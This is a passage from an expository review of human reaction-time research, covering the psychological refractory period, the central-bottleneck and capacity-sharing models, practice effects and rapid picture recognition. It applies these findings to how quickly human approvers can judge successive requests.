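Accuracy usually stays at chance for a while, rises steeply, then levels off. With two equally likely answers, a common description of the rising part is

accuracy = 50% + *L* × (1 − exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t* is the response time, *t*₀ is the time at which accuracy leaves chance, *r* is how fast it rises after that, and *L* is how far it can rise. If *t*₀ is 200 ms, *r* is 10 per second and *L* is 50 percentage points (invented figures), accuracy reaches 70% at 250 ms, 82% at 300 ms and 93% at 400 ms.

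Heitz and Engle used the deadline method in 2007 to compare people with high and low working memory capacity, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They showed a row of letters and asked whether the middle one was an H or an S, with time limits from 200 to 700 ms. Both groups were near chance at their fastest and seemed to reach the same accuracy given enough time. In between, the accuracy of people with low capacity rose more slowly when the surrounding letters pointed to the wrong answer.

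Experimenters can't directly observe *t*₀, the moment when accuracy rises above chance, so they estimate it by fitting a curve. Just after *t*₀, people may be right 55% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 responses at that speed. A small study that relies on the first clearly accurate responses will tend to overestimate *t*₀.

In *Independence of Movement Preparation and Movement Initiation*, Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer (2016) used a forced-response task in which people reached for a visible target. Participants could move accurately about 80 ms earlier than their normal reaction times suggested, a reduction of about a third. That implies a normal reaction time of about 240 ms and accurate movements from about 160 ms. The researchers think people usually wait longer than necessary to avoid moving before the movement is ready.

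Reaching for a target is one of the most direct responses, so 160 ms is too short for a choice that depends on a rule. Still, the result suggests that ordinary reaction times include some spare time, even when people try to be quick. A minimum approval time based on average reaction times could therefore be too high, by perhaps 80 ms.

### Sensing the muscle or moving it

A machine can shorten the last part of a response by using electrodes on the skin to detect the muscle's electrical activity before the finger moves. This could save at most the delay between that activity and the muscle's pull, which ranges from 8.5 to 125 ms.

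The decision is still the person's, because the brain has already sent the command. But people sometimes begin to tense the wrong finger and stop before the key goes down. A key does not register these partial errors, while a sensitive electrode may record them as answers. Raising the electrode's threshold avoids this but loses some of the time saved, as it does with starting blocks.

Other devices move the muscles directly. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used small electric currents to contract people's muscles after a target appeared. When the current came 160 ms after the target, people responded 80 ms faster than usual and still tended to feel that they had started the movement. Earlier currents would save more time, but people then feel that the machine is moving them.

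In this experiment the person had already decided to respond to every target, so the device carried out that decision a little early. An approver still has to decide which button to press. The New Zealand volunteers took over 500 ms to choose between two buttons by colour and letter, so most of them would have been far from an answer at 160 ms. A device that moved an approver's finger at that point would have to select the button itself, even if the approver felt that the choice was their own.

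## What happens when a second decision arrives before the first is finished?

When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, people answer the first about as quickly as usual and the second late, often by several hundred milliseconds. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, credits C. W. Telford with what was apparently the first demonstration of this delay, in 1931. Telford named it after the refractory period that nerve cells have just after they fire. The comparison is loose, because a nerve cell ignores an ordinary signal that comes too soon, whereas a person responds to it late. In 1952 Welford proposed the explanation that most researchers still start from, that people can select only one response at a time.

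### The two-signal experiment

Experimenters present two signals on each trial and vary the onset gap, the time between the signals' arrivals. They measure each reaction time from the arrival of its own signal, so the second reaction time doesn't include the onset gap.

*Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (Yue, Newton and Marois, 2025) reports an experiment in which 26 people did two tasks, in either order. In one, they heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching position. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed the matching key. When the second stimulus came 1,500 ms after the first, the second response took 1,072 ms, about as long as when people did that task alone. When it came 300 ms after the first, the second response took 1,607 ms. The first response was only 32 ms slower at the short gap than at the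 long one.

When two signals arrive close together, shortening the gap between them by a millisecond typically adds almost a millisecond to the second reaction time. The second response therefore can't come until a certain time after the first signal, however early the second signal arrives.

According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, pressing a button in response to one signal can delay the response to another by half a second or more. That is long enough to matter outside the laboratory, since a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 7 metres in half a second.

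### Uncertain timing, shared hands and shared senses

Uncertainty about when the second signal will come explains little of the delay in responding to it. In 1967 Bertelson used two lights, each next to its own key, and kept the gap between their onsets the same for a whole block of trials. The second response was still much slower at short gaps, and varying the gap at random slowed it only slightly more. Other experimenters showed people the first signal but told them not to respond to it. The second response then slowed very little, so the delay must come from dealing with the first signal and not merely from its appearance.

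The second response is delayed even when the two responses use different parts of the body, such as a hand and the eyes, a hand and the voice, a hand and a foot, or the voice and a foot. The delay also appears when one signal is a sound and the other a light, and Pashler found no clear evidence that it is worse when both signals go to the same sense.

Simple reactions, which Telford used in his original experiments, also slow when a second signal follows closely, but probably for a different reason than choice reactions do. In 1959 Davis combined two simple reactions, with signals starting 50 to 500 ms apart, and found that the second reaction slowed even when the first signal required no response. An extra signal seems to upset the readiness that simple reactions depend on, so Pashler bases his conclusions on choice reactions.

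### One decision at a time

Under the central bottleneck hypothesis, people can select a response for only one task at a time, so the second selection waits until the first has finished. They can still perceive the second signal while selecting the first response, and select the second response while making the first movement.

Suppose that each task needs 100 ms to perceive the signal, 150 ms to select the response and 100 ms to make it (invented figures), so each takes 350 ms alone. If both signals arrive together, the person perceives both by 100 ms and selects the first response by 250 ms. The second task waits during those 150 ms. The person then selects the second response by 400 ms and finishes making it at 500 ms.

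Van Selst and Johnston, in *Dual-task Interference When a Response is Not Required*, give a general formula for the second reaction time. Leaving out the time a person may need to switch between tasks, it is

RT₂ = max(*P*₁ + *S*₁, *gap* + *P*₂) + *S*₂ + *M*₂ − *gap*,

where *P*, *S* and *M* are the times to perceive, select and move, and the subscripts show which task they belong to. The "max" is there because the second selection starts at the later of two moments: when the first selection ends, or when the person has perceived the second signal.

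| Onset gap | Second reaction time | Delay | Second response, counted from the first signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 500 ms | 150 ms | 500 ms |
| 50 ms | 450 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| 100 ms | 400 ms | 50 ms | 500 ms |
| 150 ms | 350 ms | none | 500 ms |
| 300 ms | 350 ms | none | 650 ms |

When the second signal arrives within 150 ms of the first, the second response always comes 500 ms after the first signal. Each millisecond cut from the gap between the signals therefore adds one millisecond to the second reaction time. At a gap of 150 ms the delay is gone, even though the person doesn't make the first response until 350 ms after the first signal.

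The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long people took to select a response in the experiment with eight sounds and eight colours. When the signals were 300 ms apart, the delay was 535 ms, so selecting the first response would have taken about 835 ms if people perceived both signals equally quickly and lost no time in switching. That would be most of a reaction time of about 1,060 ms, which is plausible for eight arbitrary pairings.

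### Four predictions

Pashler compares response selection to a bank with a single teller. If the customer ahead of you takes longer at the window, you both leave later. If that customer then stops to count the money by the door, you aren't delayed. While you queue, you can fill in your deposit slip slowly without spending any longer in the bank. But extra time you spend at the window always lengthens your own visit, whether or not there was a queue.

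Each of these corresponds to a prediction about what happens when an experimenter lengthens one part of a task. The table applies the predictions to the worked example by adding 50 ms to one part at a time.

| Part made 50 ms longer | First response, no gap | Second response, no gap | Second response, 300 ms gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 ms | 500 ms | 350 ms |
| Selecting the first response | 400 ms | 550 ms | 350 ms |
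| Making the first movement | 400 ms | 500 ms | 350 ms |
| Perceiving the second signal | 350 ms | 500 ms | 400 ms |
| Selecting the second response | 350 ms | 550 ms | 400 ms |

**A slower first decision delays both responses.** Van Selst and Johnston had 20 students judge whether a tone was higher or lower than a reference tone, then identify a letter by pressing a foot pedal. When the two tones were close in pitch, responses to the tone slowed by 125 ms. Responses to the letter also slowed at the shortest gaps between the start of the tone and the start of the letter, but not at the longest gap, 1,142 ms.

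**A slower first movement delays the second response only slightly.** Pashler and Christian had people respond to the first signal with either one key press or a sequence of three. The sequence took about 489 ms longer to complete, but the second response, which was spoken, came only 64 ms later. The model predicts no delay, so the 64 ms needs another explanation. Pashler suggests that people occasionally have to correct a sequence while making it, which occupies the bottleneck again.

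**Making the second signal harder to perceive should not slow the response to it at short gaps.** This is the most distinctive prediction, since a harder task normally takes longer. When Van Selst and Johnston distorted some of the letters, responses slowed substantially at the longest gap but hardly at all at the shortest, where people had time to make out the letter while they waited.

**Making the second decision harder adds the same delay at every gap.** For the second task, McCann and Johnston had people press a key according to the size of a shape. In one condition the sizes were matched to the keys in order, and in the other the matching was shuffled. Responses took about 60 ms longer with the shuffled matching, whether the gap was short or long. If people had been able to select the second response while waiting for the first decision to finish, the extra 60 ms would have shrunk or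 disappeared at short gaps.

Reaction times to the two signals also vary together from trial to trial, as the model requires. When people are slow to answer the first signal, they tend to be slow to answer the second, and this link grows stronger as the gap between the signals gets shorter.

#### What needs the bottleneck and what doesn't

Other experiments show which mental operations have to wait. People can search a display for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while they are choosing a response to a tone as they can later, so recognising familiar things doesn't seem to have to wait. Recalling a memorised word does, as do comparing two boxes of nearly equal width and mentally rotating a letter to see whether it is a mirror image. An approver could probably recognise the words of a new request while still deciding on the previous one, but would have to wait to compare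 the request with a rule or remember whether something similar had come up before.

Deciding to do nothing also occupies the bottleneck. In Van Selst and Johnston's experiment, people pressed a key only if the tone had risen. Their response to the letter was slower at the shortest gap than at the longest, by 461 ms after a tone that required a key press and 232 ms after one that didn't. On this evidence, deciding to let a bad request lapse would delay an approver's next decision about half as much as answering it would.

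Pashler also tested whether the wait is the time people need to load a new rule for the second task. People pressed keys in response to runs of ten letters, and each letter kept the same key throughout, so there was no new rule to load. On some runs, they could see the next letter before responding to the current one. This preview removed the slowdown from making letters harder to perceive, but not the slowdown from making responses harder to select, which was just as large as without the preview. People therefore still selected responses one at a time.

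Preparing for two tasks adds some delay of its own. Both responses are usually slower than when people do either task alone, even when the gap between the two signals is long, and the second reaction time often keeps falling until the gap exceeds one second. Pashler thinks people can't prepare two sets of rules as fully as one, and that they slowly become more prepared for the second task after finishing the first.

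The experiments show where the bottleneck is much more clearly than why it exists. *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* criticizes hundreds of studies for assigning the delay to response selection without working out why that step is more easily overloaded than others. Yue and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that a general-purpose system able to learn any new task can't run two tasks at once.

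### Could people share their capacity between decisions?

The main alternative to an all-or-nothing bottleneck is that people have a fixed capacity for selecting responses and can divide it between two tasks, so that both selections proceed at once but more slowly. In a 2003 model of this kind by Tombu and Jolicœur, a person who finishes selecting one response immediately gives all the capacity to the other.

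Using the same invented times, with both signals arriving together, the results depend on how much capacity goes to the first decision.

| Capacity given to the first decision | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 350 ms | 500 ms |
| 75% | 400 ms | 500 ms |
| 50% | 500 ms | 500 ms |

The second response takes 500 ms in every row because the two selections together need 300 ms of work, however the person divides it. Sharing slows only the first response. The top row is identical to the bottleneck, which is why *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* describes the bottleneck as a special case of capacity sharing.

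The two theories are therefore hard to tell apart using second responses, so the evidence has to come from first responses. In most experiments the first response barely slows, which suggests that people give it nearly all their capacity. But most experimenters tell people to answer the first signal as fast as possible, which could explain the result.

Pashler tried to remove that pressure by asking people to treat two tasks equally. The signals arrived together on some trials and half a second or a second apart, in either order, on others. If people could share capacity, some should have worked on both tasks at once when the signals arrived together, and answered both somewhat late. Instead, some held back one answer and gave both almost simultaneously, and most gave one answer early and the other late, as the bottleneck predicts. Pashler acknowledges that a single experiment can't rule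 out sharing in general.

There is good evidence that people begin part of the second decision before they finish the first. *The central attentional limitation and executive control* (Schubert, 2008) describes experiments in which people pressed a key with one hand and then spoke a word. They pressed the left key sooner when the word they were about to say was "left". The word could have this effect only if people had begun to work it out before they finished selecting the key.

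In Schubert's explanation, response selection has two steps. A signal can activate its usual response in memory while another selection is under way, but the person can settle on that response only when the bottleneck is free. This account keeps the bottleneck but applies it to less of the process than Welford originally proposed.

The lower limit on human decision time depends little on which theory is right. Under either one, a person who faces two decisions at once finishes the second no sooner than if they had made them one after the other. The same is true of each further request in a queue.

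### Do people choose to wait?

Meyer and Kieras argued in the 1990s that people can select two responses at once and usually postpone one as a strategy, to keep their answers in the required order. If so, the delay should vanish when the first signal needs no answer. Van Selst and Johnston designed their falling tones partly to test this, and the 232 ms delay after a tone that needed no response is evidence against Meyer and Kieras's explanation.

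Paying people doesn't remove the delay either. Yue and colleagues note that people still make decisions one at a time when working on both at once would be more efficient and pay more. In one such experiment, twelve people heard one of eight sounds and saw a red or green disk. They pressed a different finger key for each sound and said one of two nonsense syllables for the disk. They had to answer the disk first, even in blocks where it appeared 300 ms after the sound.

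Someone who could make both decisions at once would use the 300 ms gap to work on the sound, and would answer it as quickly as when the two signals came together. If people could make only one decision at a time, they would have to finish with the disk first and would answer the sound 300 ms later. The experimenters showed people a diagram of this and told them that, in the blocks with the gap, they could earn the bonus of 7.8 cents a trial only by making both decisions at once.

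People answered the sound 208 ms later when the disk came after it. That is less than the 300 ms expected if people make one decision at a time, but they also made more mistakes in those blocks, which suggests that they were rushing to meet the deadline. When the experimenters repeated the test on eight people with a more generous deadline, accuracy was the same in both conditions and the difference was 288 ms, almost exactly as expected.

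The groups were small and had little practice, and the experimenters deliberately chose unnatural pairings of signals and responses. The result shows that people can't simply decide to do two new tasks in parallel, but it leaves open whether they could learn to. Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that practice had almost eliminated the delay for two easier pairings.

### Limits in movement

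In 1973 Keele proposed that the wait comes after a response has been selected, because starting one movement briefly blocks the start of another. Later experiments support a limit of this kind, though a fairly small one. *Motor Limitation in Dual-Task Processing Under Ballistic Movement Conditions* describes an experiment in which people made the first response by moving a lever along a short or a long track. The long movement took more time to carry out, and the second reaction time rose from 653 ms with the short track to 736 ms with the long one.

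Jung, Martin and Ruthruff (2020), in *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking*, asked whether people delay their second response because they are monitoring their first movement, which might take up the bottleneck, or because the two movements conflict. They compared trials in which the first signal required a key press with trials in which it didn't, and made the second response either easy or hard to select. At short gaps, the second response came later if people had to press a key for the first. Making the second response hard to select also added less time on those trials, so people must have done some of the selecting while they waited. The extra wait therefore comes just before the second movement, as Keele had suggested.

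According to the Psychonomic Society's summary, *Tracking down the bottleneck*, Klapp, Maslovat and Jagacinski concluded in 2019 that people can select two responses in parallel and that the whole delay comes from programming when each response starts. The summary reports that making the first signal harder to perceive doesn't delay the second response, but Van Selst and Johnston found that it does when the gap between signals is short. The constant 60 ms effect that McCann and Johnston found is also hard to reconcile with parallel selection. A limit on movement probably exists alongside the bottleneck in selection and adds less than 100 ms to the delay.

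### What brain recordings add

Recordings of brain activity can show directly some of the steps that researchers otherwise have to infer from reaction times.

The P3 is an electrical wave that appears on the scalp after a person has worked out what category a signal belongs to. In an experiment with twelve people, a coloured box appeared, followed by an X or an O. People responded to the letter about 220 ms more slowly when it appeared 50 ms after the box than when it appeared 350 ms after, but the P3 to the letter was only 51 ms later, so most of the delay came between identifying the letter and responding to it.

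Researchers can divide the delay at a later point using the lateralized readiness potential, a brain signal that appears when one hand prepares to move. Jung and colleagues report that when Sommer, Leuthold and Schubert shortened the gap from 700 to 100 ms, this added 245 ms before the signal and 55 ms between the signal and the movement. Most of the delay therefore came before the hand began to prepare, which fits a bottleneck in selection with a smaller limit in movement.

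#### Two decisions in one scanner

Yue and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. It normally takes too few pictures per second to follow a single decision, but they took one every 199 ms. They trained a program to recognise the pattern of brain activity for each of the eight sounds and eight colours when people did one task at a time. They then looked for the same patterns at each moment when the tasks overlapped.

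In the part of the brain that handles sound, the pattern for a sound appeared about as quickly during another task as when people did the sound task alone. In a group of areas at the front and top of the brain that are active in many kinds of difficult task, the pattern for the first task also appeared on time, but the pattern for the second peaked 697 ms later than when people did that task alone. Their responses were delayed somewhat less, by 535 ms.

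Blood flow lags several seconds behind brain activity, so these figures don't show when decisions happened. Comparing the same area under two conditions removes most of that lag. The second pattern also tended to start later in people with longer delays, but the correlation was moderate (0.44), and the length of the delay didn't correlate with when the pattern peaked.

Patterns in the areas that control the hands and eyes peaked at the same time as those in the shared areas, although movement should follow selection. Yue and colleagues suggest that these motor areas help select the response as well as carry it out. If they are right, the bottleneck spans several parts of the brain, and the boundary between selecting and moving is less sharp than in the model.

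#### Do people follow the same order every time?

Yue and colleagues averaged over many trials, which would hide any differences between trials. den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026), in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, looked for such differences in existing brain recordings of 24 people who had pressed one of three keys to name the colour of a square, then judged whether a tone was high or low. The researchers trained a program on trials with a 1,200 ms gap, where the tasks hardly overlapped, to detect when encoding of the signal, a central step and the response each began in each task. They then applied it to trials with a 300 ms gap.

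At the long gap, people almost always finished all three steps for the colour before starting on the tone. At the short gap they used six different orders, and different people preferred different ones. When people finished with the colour before encoding the tone, they answered the colour faster but less accurately. The average time for the colour was nearly the same at both gaps, 567 and 571 ms, so anyone looking only at averages would have concluded that the tone did not affect the colour response.

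Den Otter and colleagues conclude that processing has no fixed sequence and that this challenges the central bottleneck, but their data fit the bottleneck better than that suggests. In five of the six orders, the central step for the colour began before the central step for the tone, as expected if selection happens in turn. The sixth order reversed them, but a bottleneck would allow this if the person made the decisions in the opposite order. The method detects when a step starts but not when it ends, so it can't show that two central steps ran at the same time. The recordings do show that people vary in how much of the second task they fit in before finishing the first, which a single average delay hides.

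## Can practice let people make two decisions at once?

With practice, people can answer two simple signals together almost as fast as they answer either one alone. Psychologists disagree about whether practiced people make both decisions at once or make two very short ones in turn. This matters for approvals because, if people decide in turn, a longer decision would again delay the next one.

### Pressing a key while naming a tone

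*Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001) makes the strongest claim that people can make two decisions at once. Meyer and Kieras, who were on the team, had already argued that people postpone one of two decisions by choice.

In the first of three experiments, people heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". They also saw an O in one of three positions in a row and pressed the key under the matching finger. On some trials both signals came together, and on others only one did. The researchers asked people to treat the tasks equally and set no order for the answers. Each correct answer that beat a deadline earned half a cent, and each mistake lost the same amount. The researchers based the deadlines for double trials on people's own times for single signals, so nobody could earn much by doing one task and then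 the other.

The experiment ran for five sessions, with double trials starting in the second. The table gives average times for seven people. The researchers excluded an eighth, who made too many mistakes. "Alone" means a block of trials with only that task.

| Response | Session 2 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Key press, alone | 306 ms | 279 ms |
| Key press, both tasks | 352 ms | 283 ms |
| Spoken answer, alone | 604 ms | 445 ms |
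| Spoken answer, both tasks | 725 ms | 456 ms |

Doing both tasks at once slowed key presses by 46 ms at first and 4 ms by the end of practice, and slowed spoken answers by 121 ms at first and 11 ms by the end. Neither final difference was statistically significant, but with so few people the 11 ms has a standard error of 10 ms, so a true delay of 30 ms is possible. People also made slightly more spoken errors when doing both tasks (5.4% against 3.1%). These delays are still much smaller than the usual several hundred milliseconds.

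When people made two decisions at once, neither answer came sooner than it did when made alone. Someone who can make both without slowing down can make more decisions per minute, but the minimum time for any one decision stays the same.

#### The same people, told to answer in order

Schumacher and colleagues then gave the same people the standard two-signal experiment. The tone came first, the O followed 50 to 1,000 ms later, and people had to name the tone before pressing a key. They named the tone about as fast as before, but as the gap shrank, their key presses became much slower and key-press errors rose from 2.6% to 12%.

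Schumacher and colleagues conclude that such delays come from the instructions about order and priority. Those instructions must cause at least some of the delay. If a person takes 456 ms to name the tone and can't press a key until they have spoken, their response to an O that appears 50 ms after the tone must take at least 406 ms. That is about 120 ms longer than the 283 ms people had needed when they could respond in either order. But if they had selected the right key early and held it back, it is hard to see why they pressed the wrong one more than four times as often.

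#### A harder pairing

In the first experiment people usually pressed the key well before they spoke, so they may have finished selecting the key before they needed to select a word. In that case the two decisions never overlapped. The third experiment therefore gave 11 new people a key task with four positions, and the keys were not in the same order as the positions. For example, an O on the far left called for the ring finger, and an O on the far right for the middle finger. The two tasks now took about equally long when done alone.

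After six sessions, doing both tasks at once still slowed key presses by 56 ms and spoken answers by 99 ms on average. The slowdown varied widely between people, and Schumacher and colleagues sorted them into three groups by its size. The table gives times from the last session, averaged over the two tasks, and compares double trials with single signals in the same blocks.

| Cost of doing both | People | One signal | Both signals | Difference |
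|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 437 ms | 451 ms | 14 ms |
| Moderate | 2 | 428 ms | 479 ms | 51 ms |
| High | 4 | 522 ms | 693 ms | 171 ms |

Schumacher and colleagues attribute the differences to temperament, with daring people letting the two decisions overlap and cautious people finishing one before starting the other. But people who were slower at single tasks were also delayed much more by doing two at once (a correlation of 0.81). That would be expected if everyone made the decisions one at a time, because a slower first decision would hold up the second for longer. Speed can't fully explain the differences, since the two people with moderate delays were the fastest at single signals. Eleven people are too few to settle which explanation is right.

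### A bottleneck that practice hides

*Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston, 1999) used far more practice and reached the opposite conclusion. Six people trained for 36 sessions to speak in response to a sound and press a key in response to something they saw. The delay in the second response fell from 353 ms to about 40 ms, and disappeared for one person.

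Van Selst and colleagues also varied how hard the sound was to judge, how faint the visual signal was and how naturally the keys matched the visual signal. Both before and after practice, the effects on the second response at short and long gaps fitted the central-bottleneck predictions explained in the previous section. They concluded that people still made one decision at a time after practice, but with much less waiting.

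The formula for the delay shows how the waiting can vanish while the bottleneck remains. In the notation of the previous section, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2006), in *Is the psychological refractory period effect for ideomotor compatible tasks eliminated*, give it as

delay = RT₁ − *M*₁ − *P*₂ − *gap*,

where RT₁ is the first reaction time, *M*₁ the time to make the first movement and *P*₂ the time to perceive the second signal. If the result is negative, there is no delay. In the earlier worked example, with both signals arriving together, the delay was 350 − 100 − 100, or 150 ms. Suppose practice cuts the time to select a response from 150 to 30 ms. The first response then takes 230 ms and the delay is 30 ms. If the second signal also takes 30 ms longer to make out than the first, the delay is zero. The person is still selecting one response at a time, but the second selection is never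 ready to start until the first is over. Schubert calls this a latent bottleneck.

Schumacher's first experiment could be an example. If moving the finger took 100 of the 283 ms, people had chosen the key 183 ms after the signals came. If identifying the tone took about 172 ms, which is believable for a spoken answer that took 445 ms altogether, that answer would be 11 ms late. The second experiment fits too, because people had to put the slower task first and the key press had to wait for it.

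The results of the five people who slowed least in the third experiment are harder to explain this way. If the whole delay fell on one of their two answers, that answer was about 28 ms late. Unless one signal took much longer to make out than the other, deciding one at a time would have meant choosing among four shuffled keys, or among three words, in about 28 ms. In McCann and Johnston's experiment, shuffling the keys alone added about 60 ms. These five are the paper's best evidence for simultaneous decisions, although the researchers picked them out because they slowed so little.

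### Trying to tell the two apart

Researchers have looked for signs of a hidden bottleneck by retraining or retesting people under new conditions. In *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?*, Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington gave the standard experiment, which varies the gap between the two tasks' signals, to people who had already practised the tasks together. Some interference remained in all four experiments, but not in the pattern that a bottleneck predicts. They concluded that practice can remove the bottleneck, and that the remaining interference has other sources, such as competition between the mental codes that the two tasks use.

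Some researchers found no bottleneck even with an unusual pairing of senses and responses, but others did. According to *Separation of Tasks Into Distinct Domains, Not Set-Level Compatibility, Minimizes Dual-Task Interference*, a later practice study found signs that people bypassed the bottleneck when they spoke in response to sounds and pressed keys in response to sights, but not when the pairing was reversed. Schumacher and Van Selst both used the first, more natural pairing. Two approval requests on one screen, both answered with a mouse, would compete for the same eyes and the same hand, and none of the near-perfect results described here comes from such a setup.

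*How does practice reduce dual-task interference* (2006) varies what people practise to compare three possibilities: that people learn to merge two tasks into one, that a task becomes automatic and no longer needs the bottleneck, or that selection only gets shorter. People practised the first task, the second task or both together, and then everyone did both. If people learn to merge the tasks, only those who practised both together should benefit. Stefani, Sauter and Mack (2025), in *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation*, summarise the results as support for automatic processing of at least one task, mainly when the tasks are simple and compatible.

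In a newer explanation, the bottleneck remains but people get better at switching between tasks. Schubert, Kübler and Strobach call this the "memory hypothesis" in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* (2024). On this hypothesis, beginners load the rule for the first task into working memory, use it, and only then load the rule for the second. Practised people load both rules at the start, so they can begin selecting the second response as soon as they have selected the first. This would explain why practising two tasks together usually helps more than practising each separately. It would also explain why most of the gain appears in the slower task, usually the spoken one, because that task has to wait for the switch.

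Stefani and colleagues tried to produce perfect sharing. Thirteen students practised for nine sessions of about an hour, with only two tones and two positions. At the end, key presses were no slower when students did both tasks than when they did one, but spoken answers were still 46 ms slower. The students also made nearly twice as many errors as Schumacher's volunteers. Stefani and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the lack of payment for correct answers and an emphasis on speed.

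In *Uncorking the central bottleneck*, Lyphout-Spitz, Maquestiaux and colleagues report that people can do even new tasks in parallel if they are well prepared. The researchers mixed in trials with only the second task, to keep people ready for it, and nearly half of the participants then bypassed the bottleneck. If this holds up, long practice is only one way to prepare for two tasks, though more than half of the participants would still have queued their decisions.

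Practice removes most of the delay, and much of that reduction probably comes from selecting each response faster. Some people may also learn to select two responses at once. Response times alone are rarely enough to distinguish these explanations, and experiments designed to do so have produced conflicting results.

### Repeating a heard word

Some tasks might avoid the bottleneck without any practice. When a person repeats a word they have just heard, the signal resembles what they hear themselves say. Psychologists call such tasks ideomotor compatible, and Anthony Greenwald and Harvey Shulman proposed in 1973 that the signal triggers the response directly, without the person having to select it.

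Shin and colleagues describe two experiments in which Greenwald and Shulman had people push a joystick in the direction of an arrow and say "A" or "B" when they heard that letter. In the first experiment, when the signals came close together, the second response was still about 100 ms late. In the second experiment, the researchers told people that the signals would usually come at the same time, and the delay disappeared. For nearly thirty years, psychologists widely accepted this as proof that people could do two such tasks at once.

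In 2002 Lien, Proctor and Allen ran four similar experiments and found a delay in every one. Greenwald replied that they hadn't told people to respond fast and simultaneously. In a new experiment, he found a delay of 43 ms under their instructions and none under his. But under his instructions, people made errors on 8.5% of responses when the signals came together, compared with about 6% when they came a second apart. Errors did not rise in this way under the other instructions, so people seem to have avoided the delay by making more mistakes. Greenwald's software also recorded only one of the two answers when the signals came together, so people often weren't told about their mistakes, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

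Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison in three experiments, using key presses in two and a switch in the other. When told to be fast, people responded sooner but made more errors, and their second response was still delayed. But Maquestiaux and colleagues reported in 2020 that people can bypass the bottleneck entirely with tasks of this kind. Even if they are right, this doesn't help an approver, because repeating a word requires no judgement about its meaning.

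### Who benefits, and does the skill carry over?

Age affects how much practice helps. *Can Practice Overcome Age-Related Differences in the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (2004) reports that seven blocks of practice widened the gap in delay between younger and older people. Schubert and colleagues list several studies in which practice also reduced how much performance older people lost when doing two tasks at once, though in some of these they still lost more than younger people.

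It is less clear whether the skill transfers to other tasks. Schubert and colleagues report that people who had practised two tasks together kept their advantage when a new task replaced one of them. When both tasks were new, one study found a clear advantage and another only a trend. When the tasks were difficult, practising them together brought no advantage even on the trained pair. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer* found gains on the trained tasks that did not extend to other tasks requiring people to select actions. Similarly, meta-analyses of working-memory training find improvement on other memory tests but little or none on tests of reasoning or speed.

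Stefani and colleagues added a third task, in which their 13 practised students pressed a foot pedal according to the colour of a circle. In the first session, the practised students were on average 239 ms faster than 14 newcomers. After eight sessions, the difference was 55 ms and no longer statistically significant. Both groups were still slower with more tasks, averaging 487 ms for one task, 571 ms for two and 631 ms for three.

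### Fixed signals and new requests

The experiments that came closest to perfect sharing used two or three tones, two to four positions and rules that never changed. By the end of Schumacher's first experiment, each person had answered each tone nearly 700 times. That much practice can strengthen the link between a tone and a word until saying the word is almost automatic. An approver can build a similar link between "I approve" and the left button, but not between a request they have never seen and the decision to approve it.

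The novel tasks in the study by Lyphout-Spitz and colleagues don't remove this difficulty. People hadn't practised those tasks, but they knew what the second one would be and could prepare for it. An approver knows that a request is coming and which two answers are possible, but not what the request will contain.

A hidden bottleneck would make matters worse for approvals, because it stays hidden only while choosing a response takes very little time. Comparing a new request with a policy must also pass through the bottleneck, so the next decision would have to wait, however many hours the approver had practised.

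One older line of research used material that practice can't have reduced to a few fixed signals. Schubert describes people who learned, over more than 20 weeks, to read and understand a short story while writing from dictation, with very little loss of performance on either task. Understanding a story is much closer to judging a request than naming a tone is. But both tasks go on for minutes, and neither requires an answer within a fraction of a second. A person can hold a few dictated words in memory while finishing a sentence and then catch up, so doing well on both tasks doesn't show that two decisions ever happened at the same moment.

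## How long does a decision take when the request must be read and understood?

An approver has to read a request to know what it is for, whereas Hick knew what each of his lamps meant before it lit up. Understanding a request takes from a fraction of a second for a single picture to ten seconds or more for a short paragraph, depending on how much there is to take in.

### Recognising a picture or a word

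In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues measured how quickly people can tell whether a photograph shows an animal. They flashed photographs of natural scenes for 20 ms each and recorded brain activity while people responded only to those with animals. According to *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*, brain activity began to differ between photographs with and without animals after 150 ms. The earliest responses took less than 300 ms.

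Nobody had answered by 150 ms, although that figure is sometimes quoted as the time people need to recognise an animal. To find the earliest answers that depended on the picture, Thorpe's group sorted responses into 10 ms bins and looked for the first bin in which correct responses clearly outnumbered wrong ones. This came at about 260 ms for both animals and vehicles. Because 260 ms is when reliable responses begin, it should be compared with the fastest genuine simple reactions rather than their 213 ms average.

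When people answered by moving their eyes to the scene with an animal, the same measure gave 120 ms. This is earlier than the brain signal at 150 ms, so that signal can't mark when the brain first has the information.

More specific questions take longer to answer. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, found that people needed another 40 to 65 ms to decide whether an animal was a bird or a dog. Most of their mistakes were responses to other animals, and the extra time disappeared when there were no other animals to ignore. Look-alike letters slowed the New Zealand volunteers in much the same way.

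Experiments that flash pictures very briefly can make recognition seem faster than it is. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, people did clearly better than chance at naming what a picture showed after seeing it for 17 ms or less. But *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* points out that the length of the flash measures only how long the eye needs to take the picture in; the brain keeps working after the picture has gone.

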